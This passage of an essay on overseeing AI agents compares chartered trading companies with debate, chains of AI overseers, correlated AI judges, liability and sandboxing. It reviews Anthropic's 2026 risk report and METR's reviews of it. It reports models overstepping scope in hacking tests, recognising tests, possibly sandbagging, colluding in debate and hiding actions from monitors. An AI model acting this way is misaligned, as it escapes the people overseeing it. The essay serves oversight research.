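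The judge would need to read very little of this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of s simple steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge then has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or single yes-or-no values. For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits: 20 for the number of the step that Bob named, and three for Alice's values for that step and its inputs. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, and a judge who never makes a mistake.

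*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses flaws that neither side can locate. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. To defend her claim, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the first version of the proof.

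This method rejects some true arguments. If a small change in the probabilities would overturn Alice's conclusion, Bob can win even though she is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simpler method, in which Bob either picks one of Alice's smaller claims to examine or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it, and that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, no more than half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are false examples. Bob picks one of her examples at random. His chance of picking a false one is at least

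(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

and with ten such picks he has about a 94% chance of finding one. Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. A single false example would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules he can simply show that the argument is this fragile, and Alice loses.

The two sides may also have to argue about whether each paper is right, and then about the evidence for that. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, he has a 1-in-64 chance of finding the flaw in one debate and about a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 300 debates. Checking everything could mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that no debate method can do much better if it can only ask the human judge questions and receive answers.

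An argument that fails if any one of its hundred steps is wrong is extremely fragile, so these methods would reject its conclusion unless Alice could find a sturdier argument for it. They favour conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence. But if every paper rests on the same false assumption, and the judge believes it, he will accept each paper that Bob picks. Debate therefore would not correct a mistake like the one physicists made about the aether unless a debater could persuade the judge to give up the assumption.

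### Debates with human judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier tests in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a long text. Longer debates did help when the debaters had the text and the judge did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did little better than asking the judge directly. The early successes therefore depended mostly on the judge lacking information the debaters had, and the judge could have answered the questions by reading the text.

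At work, most people consult one AI system without hearing from an opposing one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. In experiments where the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and people often erred because the adviser obscured the evidence that mattered.

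In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hiding anything from the judges. Their five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the people started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for a true statement about the topic and the other for a false one.

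People who read a debate on their question went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be chance. This is some of the best evidence that debate can help people with subjects they don't know, but some of the improvement could come from guessing. Guessing between two statements gives 50% on average, so a group that starts at 41% would tend to improve if some of its members just guessed again. The benefit to an overseer would also be small. If half of an agent's acts were sound, and allowing a sound act gained 1 while allowing an unsound one lost 1, an overseer who was right 58% of the time would gain an average of 0.08 per act, compared with 0.5 for a perfect overseer.

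Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussion among the judges did not raise it further. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three times out of four, but they made up only 28% of the total.

A company with thousands of agents could not afford human judges for most debates, and debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

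People have weaknesses to exploit as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include fallacies, or emphasise what the judge had heard first, without changing the evidence in the story. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

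Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than they found. Both sides could also use the same tricks, which might then cancel out. But training selects speeches in much the same way, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

### Chains of overseers

A person who can't judge the strongest model may be able to supervise a weaker one, which could then supervise a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it is likely to succeed. They use the rating system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the agent's rating in a contest with its overseer is higher by some gap, the overseer wins with probability

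p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The overseer wins half of the time when there is no gap, and about 9% of the time when the gap is 400 points.

Suppose the agent is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability and the contest favours neither side. A model halfway between them could divide this gap into two steps of 200 points. The overseer's side wins each step with probability 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 24%. It has to win both, because a model that evaded its own overseer can't be trusted to supervise the next one. The chance of success is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, compared with about 9% for a single step of 400 points.

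A chain can help if the contest favours the overseer. She might be able to read the agent's whole log, for example, while the agent can't see how she checks it. If this advantage is worth 400 points, it cancels the 400-point gap in a single step, and she wins 50% of the time. If she splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, she has the full advantage at each step, so each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

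| Steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% |

A larger advantage makes every step safer, but long chains still aren't worthwhile for a gap of this size. Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps levels off at about 2.3 per 400 points of gap, however large the advantage. To succeed 99% of the time with two steps, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,120 points. A chain therefore makes better use of an advantage the overseer already has.

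To see how large such advantages are, Engels and colleagues had language models play four simplified games of oversight against one another, and estimated how skill at each game rose with general ability. For an agent 400 points ahead, with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 51.7% of debates and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A more hopeful finding is that more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them.

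These estimates are for models that current ones have long since overtaken, and the models opposed their overseers only because the researchers told them to. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If every model in the chain misses the same kind of fault, a fault that gets past the first overseer will probably get past the others too, however many are added.

The Company had a chain of this kind in Bengal, from directors to officials to Indian record-keepers, and at both steps the overseers knew less about the accounts than the people they supervised.

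### Readers with the same blind spots

Extra AI readers, like extra human reviewers, add little if they all miss the same errors. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine AI models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of statements. The correct answer was taken to be the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

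Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For these models φ was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same sort could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

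Agreement among such readers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when the vote was unanimous. Some of the mistakes Kohli counted may only have been minority opinions, because the human judges also disagreed about many of the pairs. But on three other sets of questions, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges.

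In Litvak's test, combining models raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91. Litvak counted an error as caught if any one model noticed it, while a majority vote discards an objection that only one model makes, which is why the results seem to conflict. The blind spots overlapped in Litvak's test as well. The nine general-purpose entries in the results all missed the same 9 errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, that would have happened with about one error in 2,000.

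Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Two different AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. Part of this difference probably comes from the five-point limit, because short lists of major problems are more likely to match than long lists that include minor ones. Even so, three AI reviewers together made fewer than half the criticisms that people made.

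An overseer with several AI readers should therefore check every objection they raise, instead of counting how many readers approve. This takes more of her time, because more readers raise more false alarms as well as finding more real problems.

She should also avoid using the agent's own model as the reader if she can. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which AI evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. A reader with this bias would be most lenient towards agents from its own model family.

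### Collusion and trust

Mill valued double revision partly because the two sets of clerks who read each despatch had different masters. Two copies of one model have the same developer and the same training, and debate works only if they oppose each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The debaters might not need to exchange messages, since two copies that reason alike could each decide not to mention the same fault.

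Rewarding only the winner discourages collusion, because a debater gains by exposing its opponent. But the reward may not be enough if training has also given both models another aim that they can serve better by keeping quiet. A reader from a different developer would probably be less likely to collude, but it would offer less protection against honest mistakes, since Kohli's models came from seven families and still made many of the same mistakes.

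However the overseer arranges her AI readers, she may end up relying on a system that she can't check any better than she could check the agent. A director of the Company could question the clerk who had written a summary, but a persuasive answer from an AI reader may show only that the reader is good at persuading. The overseer can plant errors in the record and measure how many the reader catches, as she could with a human reviewer, but this only tests for errors that somebody knows how to plant.

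An overseer who knows how often an AI reader catches faults can estimate how many of the outputs it passes are faulty. Suppose that 5% of an agent's outputs are faulty, and that the reader catches 71% of the faults and never objects to a sound output. Only about 1.5% of the outputs it passes will be faulty. But if the agent makes mainly the kinds of mistake that this reader overlooks, whether by design or because the two had similar training, the figure will stay close to 5%, and the reader's report won't show the difference.

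## Control that does not depend on understanding

When neither an overseer nor any reader she trusts can follow what an agent did, she can still reward or penalise the agent for its results, restrict what it can do, or trust it because its earlier work turned out well. The trading companies used all three methods with men they could not watch. These methods do not require an overseer to understand the agent's reasoning, but she still has to recognise simpler things, such as a bad result or a breached restriction.

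### What a Company servant stood to lose

In the early eighteenth century the East India Company paid a writer, or junior clerk, about £5 a year and a senior merchant about £40. Few men would have gone to Bengal for that salary, but they went because the Company let them trade between Asian ports for their own profit, provided they stayed out of its trade with Europe. A recruit also signed a bond before he sailed, and friends or relatives promised to pay the Company a fixed sum if he cheated it.

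*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's employment contracts work, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose. The directors could not see most of what an employee did, but they could dismiss him, which would cut him off from the Company resources his private trade relied on.

An invented example shows how the four compare. Suppose a servant expects his own trade to bring him £300 a year for another ten years, and the directors have a one-in-five chance of catching any fraud. If p is that chance, V is what he would lose and G is what the fraud would bring him, he does better to stay honest when

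p · V > G

If we ignore interest, V is £3,000, so a fraud worth less than £600 would not pay. Ten years' salary at £5 a year raises that limit by only £10, and a £500 bond raises it by £100.

The arrangement also tempted a man who bought cloth for both himself and the Company to keep the better pieces, or to use Company money for his own ventures. The directors therefore had to recognise when he had served them badly. They could do so while his main job was buying cloth, because the cloth came to London and they knew how to judge it.

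Conquest upset the balance because a single fraud could now bring in far more than a career, which left the Company's men with little to fear from dismissal. A parliamentary committee reported in 1773 that princes and other Indians in Bengal had given them more than £2 million between 1757 and 1766. Clive alone received £234,000 after his victory in 1757. The directors also now had to judge tax collection as well as cloth.

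*Case Study #10* describes how the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now Canada, gave generous yearly rewards to the chief factors who ran its posts, partly to discourage them from trading on the side. Still, *Covenant Servants* notes that men on the Bay had chances to trap or trade privately and share the proceeds with the company or a ship's captain.

Historians used to think that slow communication left early chartered companies unable to control their managers. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argued that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and used employment contracts, systems of control and a suitable social structure to reduce it. Whether these measures succeeded is harder to establish. In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) fitted a mathematical model of the problem to the company's records,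 but those records are a poor guide to furs that managers successfully hid.

S. R. H. Jones and Simon Ville challenged the wider argument in 1996. They thought the chartered companies survived mainly because they had monopolies. Carlos and Nicholas defended their own view in the same journal. The Hudson's Bay Company's long life fits either account, because a monopoly could afford some theft, but the company's rewards may still have reduced it.

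The Dutch companies relied more on prohibition. *Courting conflict* (Ekama, 2018) describes how they used charters and regulations to define which trade was legal, and then fought legal battles over extradition and the proceeds of private trade. A ban works only if the overseer can find out who broke it and reach either the offender or the money.

### Guarantees for work the buyer cannot judge

A merchant could at least look at the cloth he had bought, but some qualities are hard for a buyer to judge even after the purchase. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence" qualities. One of their examples was removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he never learns whether the operation was necessary.

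Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the theory in their 2006 paper *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. An expert who diagnoses a problem and also sells the fix may do too little, do too much, or charge for work he has not done. They showed that fairly simple conditions can prevent this, even if the customer never learns to diagnose the problem.

Suppose half of payroll faults need only a patch, which costs a supplier £1,000, and the other half need a rebuild, which costs £5,000. A rebuild would fix either kind of fault, and the customer can't tell which kind she has. The supplier charges £3,500 for any repair and agrees to the job before inspecting the program. If it isn't responsible for the result, it makes the most money by patching everything. If it has to pay heavily whenever a repair fails, it will rebuild when necessary and still patch when a patch is enough,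 because the customer pays the same either way.

Liability can work even if the customer doesn't understand the fault, but she has to notice if people's pay is still wrong. Alternatively, the supplier could charge £1,500 for a patch and £5,500 for a rebuild, so that it earns the same profit on both repairs. It then has no reason to recommend the wrong one, provided the customer can tell which one she received.

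In theory, either solution should be enough. When Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested them in a 2011 laboratory experiment, liability made a large difference. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received made little difference, as did giving sellers the chance to build a reputation.

Liability does not work when nobody recognises the failure in time. For example, a company that takes an agent's bad advice to replace its payroll program may never see a clearly bad result that it could take to court. A failure may also have several possible causes. If the payroll breaks after two suppliers and the customer's own staff have changed it, a court may penalise the wrong party, and careful suppliers will charge more to cover that risk.

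A guarantee is also worth no more than its giver can pay. A supplier with £1 million in assets that risks causing a £100 million loss can itself lose at most 1% of that amount. This limit matters most for the disasters people worry about with powerful AI, some of which would cost more than any company could pay or would leave nobody to sue.

### What an AI agent could forfeit

An AI agent has no savings, no private trade and no relatives to sign a bond, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or runs it, which can try to pass the incentive on through training. This liability leaves judging the agent to a company that probably knows more about it, much as a guarantee leaves the diagnosis to the mechanic. But if the company can't follow the agent's work either, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful but doesn't help it work out what to fix.

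Developers can also withdraw or retrain a model that behaves badly. This threat would influence a model only if it had aims that withdrawal or retraining would frustrate, and nobody can yet say with confidence whether current models do. A Company servant who expected the directors to dismiss him next spring whatever he did would have had little reason to resist a bribe. Routine replacement would weaken the threat to a model in the same way, since developers replace most models within a year or so however well they behave.

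In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that the law should let AI systems make contracts and own property, so that they would gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them. An agent with property would have something to lose, as a servant with a private trade did. But the proposal works only for a system that wants things it can buy, and it would give an agent with bad aims more resources to pursue them.

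Even an agent with a lot to lose becomes harder to deter as it grows more skilled, because its overseer is less likely to catch it. In the example of the Company servant, if the chance of catching a fraud fell from one in five to one in fifty, the same £3,000 would deter only frauds worth less than £60. The overseer would have to put ten times as much at stake to deter the same frauds as before.

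Rewards have a related weakness. Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent divides its effort between several tasks, strong rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the others. An agent rewarded for every payroll complaint it resolves has a reason to satisfy the people who complain, but no reason to look for errors that nobody has noticed.

### Limits on what the agent can do

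An overseer who can't judge an agent's choices can give the agent fewer choices to make. Cornwallis's fixed land tax worked partly this way, by leaving collectors much less to decide. A company could have an agent repair a copy of the payroll program, with no access to the bank account or the internet. The agent then can't make a payment or send the staff's bank details to another server, whether or not anyone understands the repair. But these limits don't prevent flaws in the repair itself, so the program may still pay people wrongly once the company starts using it.

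The overseer has to know which powers are dangerous and whether the limits on them are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a limit that was supposed to be in place was not. During tests of hacking skill, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the open internet.

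Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (the models' logs). The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company found the fourth case only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

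The search is reassuring, although one of the company's own models did the reading. A much smaller check would probably have exposed the fault before the model started work. Someone with no knowledge of hacking could have tried to open a public web page from inside the test environment.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the model could reach systems outside the simulation, whether it kept to the task depended on its own conduct. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

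Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A working barrier would have contained both faults without anyone having to fix them first.

Barriers can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automatic filters that are part of its protection against chemical and biological weapons. A more skilled agent may find a way round a barrier that its overseers have tested and believe sound. Cutting off the network entirely is safer than trying to list every site the agent must not visit, because the overseer doesn't have to anticipate what a cleverer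 agent would try.

Limits also make an agent less useful. A payroll agent without internet access can't look up this year's tax rules, and one that must wait for a person to release each payment saves less of that person's time. Suppose such limits cost a company £6,000 a month in lost savings, but reduce the most the agent could lose it from £2 million to £50,000. They are worth having if the monthly chance of such a disaster is more than

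£6,000 ÷ £1,950,000 = 0.31%

or about 1 in 325. The manager can do this calculation without reading any code, but she needs some idea of the chance of a disaster, and the obvious place to look is the agent's past behaviour.

### What a good record is evidence of

To be 95% confident that the monthly risk was below 1 in 325, the manager would need about 970 months without a disaster, because an agent with exactly that risk would have a 5% chance of going that long without one. No Company servant could have served long enough to build that record, but a thousand companies using the same AI model could build it in a month, which is an advantage of agents that people can copy.

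The calculation assumes that future work will resemble past work. A thousand payrolls without a disaster are weak evidence of how an agent will handle its first merger of two companies' pension schemes, which may be difficult in ways that no payroll was. To rely on the record, an overseer has to judge whether the earlier results were really good and whether the new task is similar enough. The second judgement can be hard for someone who doesn't understand the task.

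A record of harmless tasks is even weaker evidence about tasks that offer a chance to do harm. One agent might always behave well, while another behaves well except when it has access to a bank account and believes nobody is watching. After a thousand tasks without such access, both have perfect records, so an overseer who initially thought the two equally likely has no reason to change her mind. Clive and other men who took enormous presents in Bengal had served the Company for years before anyone could offer them so much.

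Developers try to get round this by giving models apparent opportunities to misbehave in tests. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model has aims its developers did not intend.

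A few trials can also miss a common fault. Mythos 5 stayed within the intended scope in 34 of the institute's 43 runs. Someone who examined three of those 43 runs at random would have a 48% chance of seeing only runs that stayed within scope.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these grounds for trust. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. One part considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which might, for example, sabotage safety research or plant hidden weaknesses in code to help a later model.

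The argument depends heavily on the claim that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. If they lack that ability, finding no evidence of serious misalignment is a good reason to think there is none. Anthropic adds that it had not seen severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models with similar training, and that when it deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the resulting bad behaviour was not subtle.

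The company argues further that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If they catch each attempt with probability d, and attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one out of k is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Even if d, the chance of catching any single attempt, is only 10%, monitors have a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty attempts. This is a sensible argument for accepting imperfect monitors, because the company needs only one warning to start an investigation.

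Anthropic's case is also more credible because the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes or change suddenly as they grow. The hacking incidents were serious, but in Anthropic's account the models went too far to complete a task someone had set, which does not suggest a hidden long-term plan.

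Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they found the safeguards and alignment training less persuasive. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

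Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether it supported its conclusion but could not independently test the safeguards behind that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions.

An overseer who doesn't know what an agent wants still has good reason to feel fairly safe while the agent can't carry out the steps a catastrophe would require. To establish that it can't, she needs tests that the agent would pass if it had the ability, and some assurance that it is trying to pass them. Both become harder to obtain as agents improve.

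METR estimates that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year if the trend continued. Anthropic released newer models within months of the date its report covers. The security blogger's commentary also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure how much more they could do. A model capable enough to deceive its overseers might also fail a test on purpose.

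The same skills could weaken the argument about repeated attempts. If a more capable model hid its actions well enough to cut the chance of catching each attempt from 10% to 1%, the chance of catching at least one of thirty would fall from 96% to 26%. If it succeeded on the first attempt, the monitors would have only that 1% chance. Anthropic could improve its monitoring in the meantime, and its search of 481 million transcripts shows that it can examine logs at that scale. But as models become more capable, assurance has to rest on safeguards rather than on what the models are unable to do, and METR did not think assurance based on safeguards was ready.

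Some safeguards may already be weaker than they look. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored, and to training in which grading put pressure on the models' written reasoning. That pressure can make the reasoning less reliable as a warning of misbehavior.

In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's case. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR relied instead on outside evidence that the model could not do the work, including its own tests.

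By November that reassurance had weakened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much fuller access this time, but disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even the researchers at both organisations who could see the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.
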